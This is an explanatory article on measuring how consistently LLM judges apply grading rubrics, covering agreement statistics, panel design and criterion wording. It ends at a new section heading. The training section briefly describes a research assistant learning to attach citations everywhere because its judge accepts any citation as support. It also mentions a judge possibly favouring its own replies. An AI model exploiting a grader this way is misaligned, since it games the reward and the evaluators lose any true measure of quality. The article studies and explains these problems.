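# How reliably AI evaluators apply a shared rubric across many steps and items

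## What it means for an AI evaluator to apply a rubric reliably

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, instructed to grade another system's output. That output may be a chatbot's answer, an essay, or the log of an AI agent's actions on a computer. The instructions usually contain a rubric, a written list of requirements that the judge works through for every output. Evaluators use judges because many outputs have no answer key for a program to check them against, and because the people who can grade them well are slow and expensive. A judge can grade thousands of outputs in an afternoon, but it may grade the last by a different standard from the first, or use a standard other than the one in the rubric.

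Rubrics come from education, where teachers have long distinguished holistic marking (one grade for the whole essay) from analytic marking (a grade for each dimension of it). *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift in AI. Until 2023, evaluation relied largely on single overall judgments, which told developers little about why an answer had done badly. Methods such as G-Eval, introduced that year, split quality into separately scored dimensions. Later rubrics divided it further into individual criteria that an answer either meets or does not. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 such criteria covering 5,000 conversations.

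### Ten criteria and 200 reports

A foundation might use an AI research assistant to write 200 reports and then want to know which of them its staff can rely on. The staff write a rubric of ten criteria. One requires the report to state which years of literature it covers, and another requires every cited source to support the sentence that cites it. Each report is an item, and an AI judge returns a verdict of "met" or "unmet" for each item on each criterion, for a total of 2,000 verdicts. A person who needed twenty minutes per report would take about 67 hours to do the same work. If the foundation also sends the reports to two judges built on other companies' models and takes the majority verdict on each criterion, the three judges form a panel. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as the model and the rubric together. By that definition, rewording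 a criterion produces a new judge, just as swapping the model does.

The easiest check is whether the judge gives the same verdicts when it repeats the same work. It may not, because language models generate text with an element of chance. Suppose the foundation runs the whole pile again and 60 of the 2,000 verdicts change. Self-consistency is then 97%. If every criterion has a right answer, each changed verdict was wrong in one of the two runs, so the judge made at least 60 errors across both, or an average of at least 30 per run. Repeating the work therefore gives a minimum error rate but no maximum, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

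Next, the foundation can check whether different judges agree by giving the same rubric to a judge from another company and comparing the two sets of verdicts. If the verdicts differ, at least one judge is wrong, or the criterion is loose enough to allow both readings. Matching verdicts may be right, but the two judges may also have taken the same shortcut.

Neither check involves anyone who knows the subject. To check whether the verdicts are right, the foundation gives 40 of the reports to a specialist, who reads the cited sources. The judge had marked 36 of the 40 as meeting the criterion about sources on both runs, and the second company's judge had marked the same 36. The specialist finds that only 22 of them meet it. Both judges had looked for a citation after each claim, which is visible in the report, while the specialist checked whether the source supported the claim. The judges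 were wrong about 14 of the 40 reports, even though they were perfectly consistent with themselves and with each other on this criterion.

Finally, these results may not hold after a model update. Suppose the provider replaces the model in June, the new version is stricter, and the foundation grades a fresh batch of reports in July. The research assistant will appear to have got worse. Everything already checked needs checking again, since the new version may score the same report less consistently, disagree more with the other judge, or agree more with the specialist. Because a judge chosen today may not be the right choice later, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a repeatable selection procedure over any particular judge.

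### Reliability and validity

In measurement research, "reliability" means repeatability and agreement between raters, while "validity" means whether the scores capture what they are supposed to. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe a judge's agreement with itself as necessary but not sufficient. Their extreme example is a judge that always prefers the first of two answers. It would repeat itself perfectly, but its choices would carry no information about the answers' quality. Of the 16 judges they tested for both repeatability and position preference, two came partway to this extreme, with repeatability above 0.95 (1 is perfect) and a marked preference for one position. The study used pairwise comparisons, but the same reasoning applies to rubrics.

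*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested whether AI judges that apply a rubric consistently also agree with people. Two judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and nine people scored the same answers. The judges gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, but their correlations with the average human score were 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. The people correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them cannot explain the judges' low correlations. Both judges also scored too high, LLaMA-3-8B by 23 points on average. Both are small, old models that graded the output of an even weaker one, so these figures are a poor guide to how closely current judges match people. They do show that a judge can repeat its scores almost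 perfectly and still agree poorly with people.

Results for stronger judges are harder to interpret. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored how fully AI-written analyses of free-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights carried out four legal steps. The judges' chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their scores correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average of three trained law students. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were consistent with a pattern shared among models and not with human judgment. That may be correct, but the students' chance-corrected agreement with each other was only 0.09, largely because almost all their scores were near the top of the range, and so little variation would lower any judge's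 correlation with their average. The judges matched the students on 96–98% of the verdicts about whether a step was present at all, but nearly every step was present, so a judge that always answered yes would have done about as well.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the latter half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations, so that a safe reply would acknowledge the gap or ask a question. AI judges from four companies graded whether each reply had done so, and two clinicians independently graded a sample of 50 without seeing the judges' verdicts. All four judges approved 31 of the 50 replies. The stricter clinician agreed on 74% of those and the more lenient one on 84%. Unanimous verdicts were still informative, since neither clinician approved any of the six replies that all four judges had rejected. But the clinicians disagreed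 with each other on 13 of the 50, so the result of checking a judge against qualified people depends somewhat on which people do the checking.

Judges that agree with each other can also agree with an expert. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that respond to computer break-ins, uses a panel of three judges that differ mainly in strictness. A security expert graded a sample of 60 checkpoints using the same rubric, without seeing the panel's scores. The expert's and panel's scores had a correlation of 0.96 and were within one point of each other on 98% of the checkpoints. This result is much better than the legal or medical ones, though it comes from one expert in one field. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, falls in between, with its main judge agreeing with three legal experts on about 79% of item-level judgments.

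An evaluator cannot tell from the judges alone which of these situations applies, and experts are expensive. DeShong and colleagues designed their procedure around that constraint. They compared five judges on the output of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, the scores of two locally run judges tracked those of the commercial judges about as closely as the commercial judges' scores tracked each other. No dental hygiene expert had graded the responses, so they present the result as a way to choose which judge to put before experts and do not claim that its scores are correct.

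A more demanding view holds that even agreement with experts is not enough. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) contrasts the usual test in language research, which is how well an automatic grader predicts the human grade, with a legal test, which requires the grader to apply a stated standard and justify its result. If the foundation's longer reports also happened to be the better ones, a judge that rewarded length would often match the specialist without applying any of the criteria, but its accuracy would fall sharply once the research assistant began padding reports.

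### What research on human examiners had already named

Many of these problems are older than language models. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, lists four effects that researchers have documented in people who grade essays: severity, halo, central tendency and drift.

Severity is a rater's tendency to score the same items lower than other raters do; a lenient rater scores them higher. Two of the foundation's judges could rank the 200 reports in the same order while one passes 140 of them and the other passes 90. Either judge would work for picking the ten best reports, but they would produce very different sets of passing reports, and a correlation between their scores would not reveal this. This is why Sunkavalli regards agreement statistics as necessary but far from sufficient wherever a score decides who passes.

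Halo occurs when an evaluator's overall impression of a report influences scores that should be separate. An evaluator might mark a fluent report "met" for stating the years it covers, even though the report never states them. Halo is hard to detect because good reports tend to be good in several ways at once, so their scores should rise together to some extent. Only the association that remains after accounting for real differences in quality is evidence of halo.

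Central tendency is a preference for the middle of the scale. It can arise on graded criteria, but not where the only verdicts are "met" and "unmet". Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who present the rubric-grading software framework *Autorubric*, note that models asked for a direct score sometimes settle on one label, such as 3 out of 5.

Drift is a change over time in how a rater applies the same standard. A human examiner may become harsher or more generous while marking a long pile of work. A fixed model that receives each report in a fresh request carries nothing over from earlier reports, but its provider can alter or withdraw it. Providers can reassign some model names to a new version, and scores shifted in all five version changes that Sunkavalli tested.

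### Where rubric judges are in use

Two AI judges using the same rubric can rank systems in the same order but differ on whether the top system is clearly ahead. In February and March 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch graded three commercial research assistants on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 criteria in total. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, returned 5,586 verdicts in all and agreed 78.5% of the time. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, about twice the rate for criteria on enumeration or depth. Both judges ranked Google's system first, OpenAI's second and xAI's third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the top two 69% and 62% of the available credit, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003). Gemini 3 Flash gave them 81% and 77%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.219).

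In training, the verdicts change the model that produced the answers. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a judge scores each against a rubric, and the training procedure uses these scores, called rewards, to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. Chen and colleagues date the growth of rubric rewards to 2025 and 2026, and Rao and Callison-Burch include reinforcement learning with such rewards among the uses of their 2026 framework. A verdict that flips at random rewards one of two equally good answers for no reason. Over many thousands of comparisons, such flips should mostly cancel out, though they use some extra computing time, but consistent misreadings do not. If the foundation's judge went on accepting any citation as support, a research assistant trained on its verdicts would learn to attach a citation to everything. High self-consistency makes this worse because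 the judge rewards the same mistake each time.

In a safety evaluation, a lenient judge can pass a dangerous reply. Dev and colleagues tested four judges on benchmarks of safety, persuasion, misuse and agent behaviour, and none was reliable on all of them. Even changes to text formatting could affect a judge's accuracy. Afrasyab, who works outside the companies whose models were tested, shows that the choice of judge can change a study's conclusion. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14% of its own replies as unsafe and overconfident, which made it second-best of four models. Judges from the other three companies put its rate at 30%, close to the worst. Some of that difference reflects general leniency, since GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall, and 50 conversations are too few to establish whether it also favoured its own replies. The full panel ranked GPT-5.5 third, and the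 order of the four models stayed the same whichever single judge Afrasyab removed.

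## Measuring agreement between raters

The share of verdicts on which two raters agree is easy to calculate, and evaluators usually report it first. It can mislead, because two raters who pass almost everything will agree most of the time even if they have different ideas of what counts as a failure.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose the foundation splits its ten criteria into five harder and five easier ones. Two judges, A and B, grade all 200 reports, which gives 1,000 pairs of verdicts for each group of criteria.

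| | Harder criteria | Easier criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Both "met" | 750 | 900 |
| A "met", B "unmet" | 50 | 50 |
| A "unmet", B "met" | 50 | 50 |
| Both "unmet" | 150 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | −0.05 |

Raw agreement is 90% for both groups. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other:

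κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. On the harder criteria, each judge marks 80% of verdicts "met". If their verdicts were unrelated, both would be "met" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both "unmet" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69, which means the judges achieved 69% of the agreement possible beyond chance. On the easier criteria, each judge marks 95% of verdicts "met". Chance agreement rises to 0.905, slightly above the observed 0.90, and kappa is −0.05.

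The judges match nine times out of ten, yet their kappa is near zero, a combination statisticians call the kappa paradox. The low kappa reflects a real problem. Each judge returned 50 "unmet" verdicts on the easier criteria, and none of them coincided, though two or three would have if each judge had scattered its 50 at random. A foundation that wants to find the reports that break an easy criterion would get an entirely different list from each judge. The low kappa matters much less if the foundation only wants to know what share of verdicts are "met", because both judges put that share at 95%.

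Real evaluations show the same pattern. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of their annotations, but kappa was only 0.067 because nearly all the annotations were "correct". *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about computational science, compares AI judges with human raters on 80 cases. In one comparison, raw agreement on whether the task was finally resolved was 87.5%, with a kappa of 0.64. Raw agreement on whether the model's memory was consistent was 83.8%, but kappa was 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.46 because there were so few cases. The gap can also be large without an extreme imbalance in the labels. Norman and colleagues found raw agreement 33 to 41 percentage points above kappa on one widely used benchmark.

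### Measures for unbalanced verdicts

Some researchers replace kappa when they expect one verdict to dominate. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) and Gwet's AC1 instead. On 200 pairs of answers, most of which its human annotators judged equivalent, raw agreement was 92.0%, PABAK was 0.840 and AC1 was 0.918.

These alternatives avoid the paradox by giving up much of what kappa measures. With two possible verdicts, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds nothing to the raw figure. It would be 0.80 for both groups of the foundation's criteria. AC1's estimate of chance agreement shrinks as verdicts become more lopsided. AC1 would be 0.85 for the harder criteria and 0.89 for the easier ones, even though the judges never agreed on a single failure on the easier criteria. The foundation would not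 learn from either figure about the problem that kappa exposes. A better remedy is to publish the four counts and, where possible, to grade more items that are likely to fail.

Two other measures suit cases where one rater serves as the reference. If judge B in the table were a trusted specialist, judge A would be right on 750 of the specialist's 800 "met" verdicts for the harder criteria (94%) and on 150 of the 200 "unmet" verdicts (75%). Balanced accuracy is the mean of these two rates, which here is 84%. On the easier criteria, the rates would be 95% and 0%, for a balanced accuracy of 47%. A judge that passed everything would score 50%, no matter how rare failures were.

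Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for each verdict. F1 for "unmet" is twice the number of cases that both raters marked "unmet", divided by the two raters' combined total of "unmet" verdicts. On the harder criteria this is 300 / 400, or 0.75. F1 for "met" is 1,500 / 1,600, or 0.94, so macro F1 is 0.84. On the easier criteria, macro F1 is 0.47. Macro F1 equals balanced accuracy here only because the judge and the specialist use "unmet" equally often.

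Agreement measures respond differently when the mix of items changes. Suppose judge A is still right on 94% of met criteria and 75% of unmet ones, but the share of criteria that are truly met rises from 80% to 95%. Raw agreement with the specialist rises from 90% to 93%, while kappa falls from 0.69 to 0.48 and macro F1 from 0.84 to 0.74. Balanced accuracy stays at 84%. A drop in kappa between two rubrics, or between two batches of reports, may therefore mean only that unmet criteria are rarer.

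### Statistics that coincide on binary verdicts

Papers often support a claim of agreement with several coefficients. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show that five common ones are equal on binary verdicts whenever both raters use both verdicts: Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Spearman's correlation, for instance, is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks. With only two possible values, ranking replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers in the same order, which does not change the correlation. Reporting several of these coefficients therefore provides no more evidence of agreement than reporting one.

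Kappa differs from this shared value, which Rao and Callison-Burch call phi, only when the raters use "met" at different rates, and it is then closer to zero than phi. In one of their examples, with 100 verdicts, the human marks 50% "met" and the judge marks 60%, which gives a kappa of 0.400 and a phi of 0.408. They recommend reporting kappa alongside accuracy partly because the gap between kappa and phi measures this mismatch. The gap is rather insensitive, though, since a ten-point difference in "met" rates produced a gap of less than 0.01. Comparing the two rates directly is easier.

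None of these coefficients shows which rater is more lenient. Suppose a specialist marks 500 of 1,000 criteria "met", and a judge marks the same 500 and another 300 "met". Raw agreement is 70%, kappa is 0.40 and phi is 0.50. If the specialist instead marks 800 "met" and the judge marks only 500 of those "met", all three figures are the same, although the foundation would need to make the first judge stricter and the second more lenient. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend that evaluators publish all four counts, or at least precision (the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of truly met criteria that the judge marks "met").

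Judges can differ in this way even when they receive identical instructions. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gave three models the same prompts for annotating medical answers. Llama marked nearly every answer as meeting two of the criteria, while Olmo and Qwen were generally stricter. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.118 and never reached 0.5.

### Graded scores and differences in strictness

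On a scale from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement, the same as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a cost that grows with its size:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed cost) / (average cost expected by chance)

With quadratic weights, the usual choice, the penalty for a disagreement is the square of the distance between the scores, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses quadratically weighted kappa for its ordered scores and ordinary kappa for unordered labels.

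Raters can have a high weighted coefficient and still often give different scores. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three judges scored 300 items on a five-point scale. They gave the same score in 59% of comparisons and scores within one point in 92%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is used for panels and can also weight disagreements by size, was 0.82. That is good agreement for ranking answers, but the judges would often differ on whether an answer deserved a 4 or a 5.

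Correlation misses a constant difference in severity because of how it is calculated. Suppose judge A gives five reports 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 points, and judge B gives each report 20 points fewer. Pearson's correlation is calculated from each score's distance from that judge's own average:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Judge B's average is also 20 points lower, so subtracting each judge's average from their scores removes the gap. Both judges' scores differ from their averages by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and the correlation is 1. Rank correlations are also 1, because both judges put the reports in the same order.

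The intraclass correlation (ICC) is, in general, the share of variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items. Its consistency version ignores constant differences between raters and equals 1 in this example. Its absolute-agreement version detects those differences and counts them as error. The variance among the reports is 250 and the variance between the judges' averages is 200, so this ICC is 250 / 450, or 0.56. Quadratic-weighted kappa also falls when one judge is stricter, because it estimates the same kind of quantity, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains. The mean signed difference, here 20 points, shows the size and direction of the gap, and *M-GATE* reports it beside the correlation between its judges and its human raters.

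### Panels and missing verdicts

Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time, so a panel of six judges has fifteen kappas. Fleiss's kappa combines them into one coefficient by averaging agreement over all pairs of judges and calculating chance agreement from the panel's overall rate of each verdict. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can use a distance suited to binary, ordered or numerical scores. It also works when some verdicts are missing, because it counts only the pairs of verdicts that exist. If one of the foundation's judges timed out on 15 reports, the evaluator could still use the other judges' verdicts on those reports.

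For complete sets of binary verdicts the choice hardly matters. Rao and Callison-Burch give an exact relation between alpha and Fleiss's kappa (κ_F), where N is the number of verdicts each judge returns and R is the number of judges:

α = κ_F + (1 − κ_F) / (N × R)

With three judges giving 100 verdicts each and a Fleiss's kappa of 0.6, alpha exceeds kappa by about 0.001. The difference shrinks as the number of verdicts grows.

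This relation exposes a problem in *InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a medical AI study that trained a small model on rubric scores. To check the scoring, the researchers had six judges grade replies to 200 medical cases, which produced about 14,500 verdicts. They report an alpha of 0.999 but a mean pairwise Cohen's kappa of 0.439, and attribute the difference to heavily imbalanced verdicts.

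Imbalance cannot explain the discrepancy between alpha and kappa, because they correct for chance in almost the same way and imbalance lowers both. On the foundation's easier criteria, where 95% of verdicts are "met", alpha and kappa are both −0.05. If Fleiss's kappa were 0.439 for the medical panel, the formula would put alpha less than 0.0001 above it. Fleiss's kappa can differ somewhat from the average of the pairwise Cohen's kappas when judges differ in strictness, but it is usually lower, which would widen the discrepancy.

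The definition of alpha leads to the same conclusion. A value of 0.999 means the judges disagreed one-thousandth as often as chance would predict. Chance disagreement on binary verdicts is at most about 50%, so two judges would on average have disagreed on at most one verdict in 2,000. Judges that disagreed so little compared with chance would also have pairwise kappas close to 1. The 0.999 must therefore come from an error or a calculation on different data, and the 0.439 is the more credible figure for agreement on single verdicts.

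In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), three judges labelled whether each of 10,992 items asserted an error. Raw agreement was about 95%, pairwise kappas ranged from 0.748 to 0.785, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.763. Alpha for the same labels would also be 0.763, as the formula predicts.

### The Spearman–Brown formula

Wang and colleagues also combined each judge's verdicts into one score per case and reported two intraclass correlations, 0.553 for a single judge and 0.881 for the panel. The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from educational testing, links such figures. If one judge has reliability ρ, the average of K judges has reliability

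ρ_K = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

For six judges, the numerator is 6 × 0.553 = 3.318 and the denominator is 1 + 5 × 0.553 = 3.765, which gives 0.881, as reported. Averaging helps because real differences between cases affect every judge's score in the same direction, while the judges' individual errors partly cancel. The gains shrink as the panel grows. The formula gives 0.71 for two judges and 0.79 for three, and eight judges are needed to exceed 0.90.

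The exact match confirms that the two figures, which the paper gives the same label, describe one judge and the average of six. This version of the ICC for a panel is the Spearman–Brown projection of the ICC for one judge, calculated from the same variances, so the match does not test the formula. The projection that two more judges would bring the panel to 0.90 assumes that they would be about as reliable as the existing ones and make unrelated errors. The other five judges' kappas with GPT-4.1 ranged widely, from 0.235 for Qwen3-4B to 0.653 for GPT-OSS-120B, so adding more models like Qwen3-4B would probably help less than the formula predicts.

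The panel's agreement figures also depend on whether verdicts are compared one by one or added up by case. Wang and colleagues selected 60 cases on which the judges disagreed, and a physician graded them without seeing the judges' verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B matched the physician on 79.6% of individual verdicts, with a kappa of 0.578. When the verdicts were added up by case, the rank correlation between the model's scores and the physician's was 0.888. A judge can therefore be useful for ranking whole replies but make too many mistakes on individual criteria for a developer to rely on it when deciding what to fix.

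### Generalizability theory

The Spearman–Brown formula treats every source of error as one quantity, so it can predict the effect of adding judges but cannot compare that with the effect of adding criteria or repeats. Generalizability theory makes that comparison possible. It begins with a generalizability study, or G-study, in which several judges grade the same reports on the same criteria, preferably more than once, and the evaluator estimates how much of the variance in the verdicts comes from each source. The figures below are invented for the foundation's reports, with "met" scored as 1 and "unmet" as 0.

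| Source of variance | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Some reports are better overall | 0.040 |
| Criterion | Some criteria are harder to meet | 0.020 |
| Judge | Some judges are stricter | 0.005 |
| Criterion × judge | A judge is strict on a particular criterion | 0.005 |
| Report × criterion | A report is strong on some criteria and weak on others | 0.060 |
| Report × judge | A judge favours particular reports | 0.010 |
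| Report × criterion × judge | A judge reads one criterion differently on one report | 0.060 |
| Repeats | The same judge changes its verdict on a second run | 0.040 |

An evaluator can estimate these values from averages. The reports' average scores differ partly because the reports differ in quality and partly because of leftover noise, which shrinks as each average covers more criteria. The evaluator measures the noise from the variation that report and criterion averages leave unexplained, then subtracts its contribution to estimate the real differences between reports. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that the full breakdown requires repeated runs because, with one run per judge, an evaluator cannot tell a stable, peculiar reading of a criterion from chance variation.

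The second step is a decision study, or D-study, which projects the reliability of designs that the evaluator has not yet tried. For ranking reports, the generalizability coefficient G is

G = V(report) / (V(report) + error)

V stands for a variance from the table, and the error is the sum of four terms:

- V(report × criterion) / number of criteria
- V(report × judge) / number of judges
- V(report × criterion × judge) / (criteria × judges)
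- V(repeats) / (criteria × judges × repeats)

With ten criteria, one judge and one run, the error is 0.006 + 0.010 + 0.006 + 0.004, or 0.026. G is then 0.040 / (0.040 + 0.026), or 0.61.

| Criteria | Judges | Runs per judge | Verdicts for 200 reports | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6,000 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 6,000 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 12,000 | 0.83 |

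Running the same judge three times and running three judges once each both take 6,000 verdicts. Here the repeats barely help, because most of the error comes from how this judge interprets the criteria, which doesn't change between runs. Repeats would help more with a judge whose verdicts were very unstable. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found low agreement when models rated the same text repeatedly with the same prompt, so evaluators should estimate this variance for their own judge before choosing between repeats and additional judges.

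The calculation also depends on whether the foundation wants to generalize beyond the ten criteria. The table's figures assume that they are a sample of many that could have been used. If the foundation cares only about those ten, a report's strengths and weaknesses across them are part of what it wants to measure. The report × criterion variance then counts as signal instead of error, and G for one judge and one run rises from 0.61 to 0.70.

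The error for ranking leaves out a judge's overall severity. An evaluator who needs accurate absolute scores, for instance to apply a pass mark, has to add the judge variance divided by the number of judges, and the criterion × judge variance divided by the number of criteria times the number of judges.

The analysis also misses errors that all the judges share, such as accepting any citation as support. Reports with more citations would then score higher with every judge on every run, and G would go up.

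### Choosing a measure and reporting it

The right measure depends first on what kind of verdict the judge returns and how many raters there are.

| Data | Main measure | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, binary verdicts | Cohen's kappa | Raw agreement and the four counts |
| Judge against a trusted reference, binary verdicts | Balanced accuracy or macro F1 | Accuracy on met and unmet criteria separately |
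| Two raters, short graded scale | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Exact agreement and mean signed difference |
| Two or more raters, numerical scores | Intraclass correlation for absolute agreement | Mean signed difference, and whether the figure is for one judge or the panel's average |
| Panel, complete binary verdicts | Fleiss's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha | Each judge's counts |
| Panel with missing verdicts | Krippendorff's alpha, with a distance that fits the scale | Share of verdicts missing |

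A coefficient is still ambiguous until the evaluator explains how the verdicts were pooled. For the foundation's two judges, kappa is 0.69 on the harder criteria and −0.05 on the easier ones, and the average of the two is 0.32. Pooling all 2,000 pairs of verdicts into one table gives 0.54. For rubrics with more than a handful of criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting agreement on pooled verdicts, agreement averaged over criteria, and agreement on the final result for each item.

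Pooling criteria can even produce agreement beyond chance when there is none on any single criterion. Suppose both raters mark one criterion "met" 80% of the time and another 5% of the time, but their verdicts on each criterion match no more often than chance. Kappa is 0 for each criterion but 0.58 when the two are pooled, because both raters mark the easier criterion "met" more often than the harder one. That shared pattern does not help distinguish one report from another.

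A single overall figure can also hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared the majority vote of three judges with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 on individual criteria. If one rater marks every report as meeting a criterion, kappa is uninformative and phi is undefined. Rao and Callison-Burch advise listing such criteria with their counts and marking the coefficient as not available, because omitting them without saying so changes what the average covers.

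If judges may answer "cannot assess", the evaluator must also decide how to treat those abstentions when calculating agreement. In Rao and Callison-Burch's example, a judge and a human grade 100 items and each abstains on 20. Leaving out every item on which either abstained gives a kappa of 0.416 on the remaining 70. Counting abstentions as "unmet" gives 0.394, and treating them as a third verdict gives 0.370. The differences are modest here, but the three figures measure different things. Leaving out abstentions measures the judge only on items where both raters gave a verdict, which may be the easy ones, so the evaluator should also report how many items remain.

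Every coefficient also needs a confidence interval. A common method, the bootstrap, draws many random samples from the data with replacement, recalculates the coefficient for each and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The foundation should draw whole reports, each with all its verdicts. Drawing verdicts individually would usually make the interval too narrow, because it would treat all 2,000 as independent even though one misunderstanding of a report can affect several criteria.

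No single kappa threshold establishes that a judge is good enough in every setting. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* cites 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement between human annotators. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of published evaluations, the median kappa between judges and human experts was 0.78 across the ten studies that reported one. But the same judge's kappa can fall from 0.69 to 0.48 when failures become rarer, so a fixed threshold favors judges tested on items split evenly between passes and failures. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* uses a better standard, comparing the judge's kappa with the range of ten pairwise kappas among five people who grade the same items. The mix of verdicts then affects the human kappas as well as the judge's.

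*KoAGE* (2026), a benchmark of Korean neologisms, covers most of what a reader needs in a short report. It follows Rao and Callison-Burch's earlier advice to give raw agreement, kappa, the sample and the direction of disagreement. On 150 judgments, its judge agreed with a human expert 81.3% of the time on a three-level scale, with a kappa of 0.72. Kappa was 0.85 when the model being tested saw only the new word and 0.57 when it also saw the word in use, so the overall figure overstates how well the judge agreed with the expert on the second kind of answer.

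## Writing criteria that different judges read the same way

Suppose the first draft of the foundation's rubric contained the criterion "The report is well sourced." One judge might look for many citations, another for recent ones, and a third for sources that support the text. All three would be following the rubric, but their kappa could still be low. The staff would have to rewrite the criterion until it allows only one reading.

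School testing has the same problem with human markers. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* gives an example of specific wording: "Response includes the required concept and provides two supporting details." Making wording more specific in this way improved agreement between markers by up to 30%.

### One condition per criterion

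"Well sourced" combines at least three requirements: that claims have citations, that the sources are recent, and that each source supports the sentence that cites it. If a single criterion covers all three, each judge has to decide how to score a report that meets only two. The foundation therefore splits it into three criteria. The third now reads "Each cited source supports the sentence that cites it."

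Splitting a rubric into separate scores does not reliably raise agreement with people, though. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B grade student essays and how well chatbots followed instructions, giving either one overall score or a score for each quality. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. On the essay task with the most complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o's tau was 0.437 for the overall score and slightly higher for four of the five separate qualities. On a task with a simpler rubric, it was 0.629 overall and between 0.510 and 0.652 for the separate qualities. On instruction-following, it fell from 0.536 to 0.464 when requirements were scored separately, even with a separate request for each. The essay comparison is rough because different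 people gave the overall and the separate scores. A better reason to split a rubric is that separate scores show staff which requirement causes the disagreement.

### A fixed reference for every fact

If a criterion leaves out a fact needed for grading, each judge has to recall it, and different models recall different things. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) illustrates rubric grading with a criterion that requires a medical reply to name a standard second-line class of drug and a correct initial dose that follows the guidelines. Two judges could apply different guidelines, and their verdicts would not show it. If the criterion listed the acceptable drugs and doses, the judges would only have to compare the reply with the list.

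Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer indirect evidence in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. They compared the average scores that six models and twelve graduate students gave to items from six benchmarks. When items were scored from 0 to 5, the intraclass correlation between the two groups was 0.86 to 0.91 for sentence similarity, toxicity and moral choices, but only 0.52 to 0.58 for summaries, truthfulness and open-ended chatbot answers. They attribute the low figures to items that are hard to score without more context or a reference. They did not test this explanation by adding references, and these tasks are also more subjective, so the missing references may explain only part of the gap.

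The foundation's criterion uses the source as its reference. A judge that receives only the report can do little more than look for a citation, as the first two judges did, so the staff send the relevant passages with each report and instruct the judge to rely on them. In the criterion on recent sources, they replace "recent" with a date.

### Binary and graded verdicts

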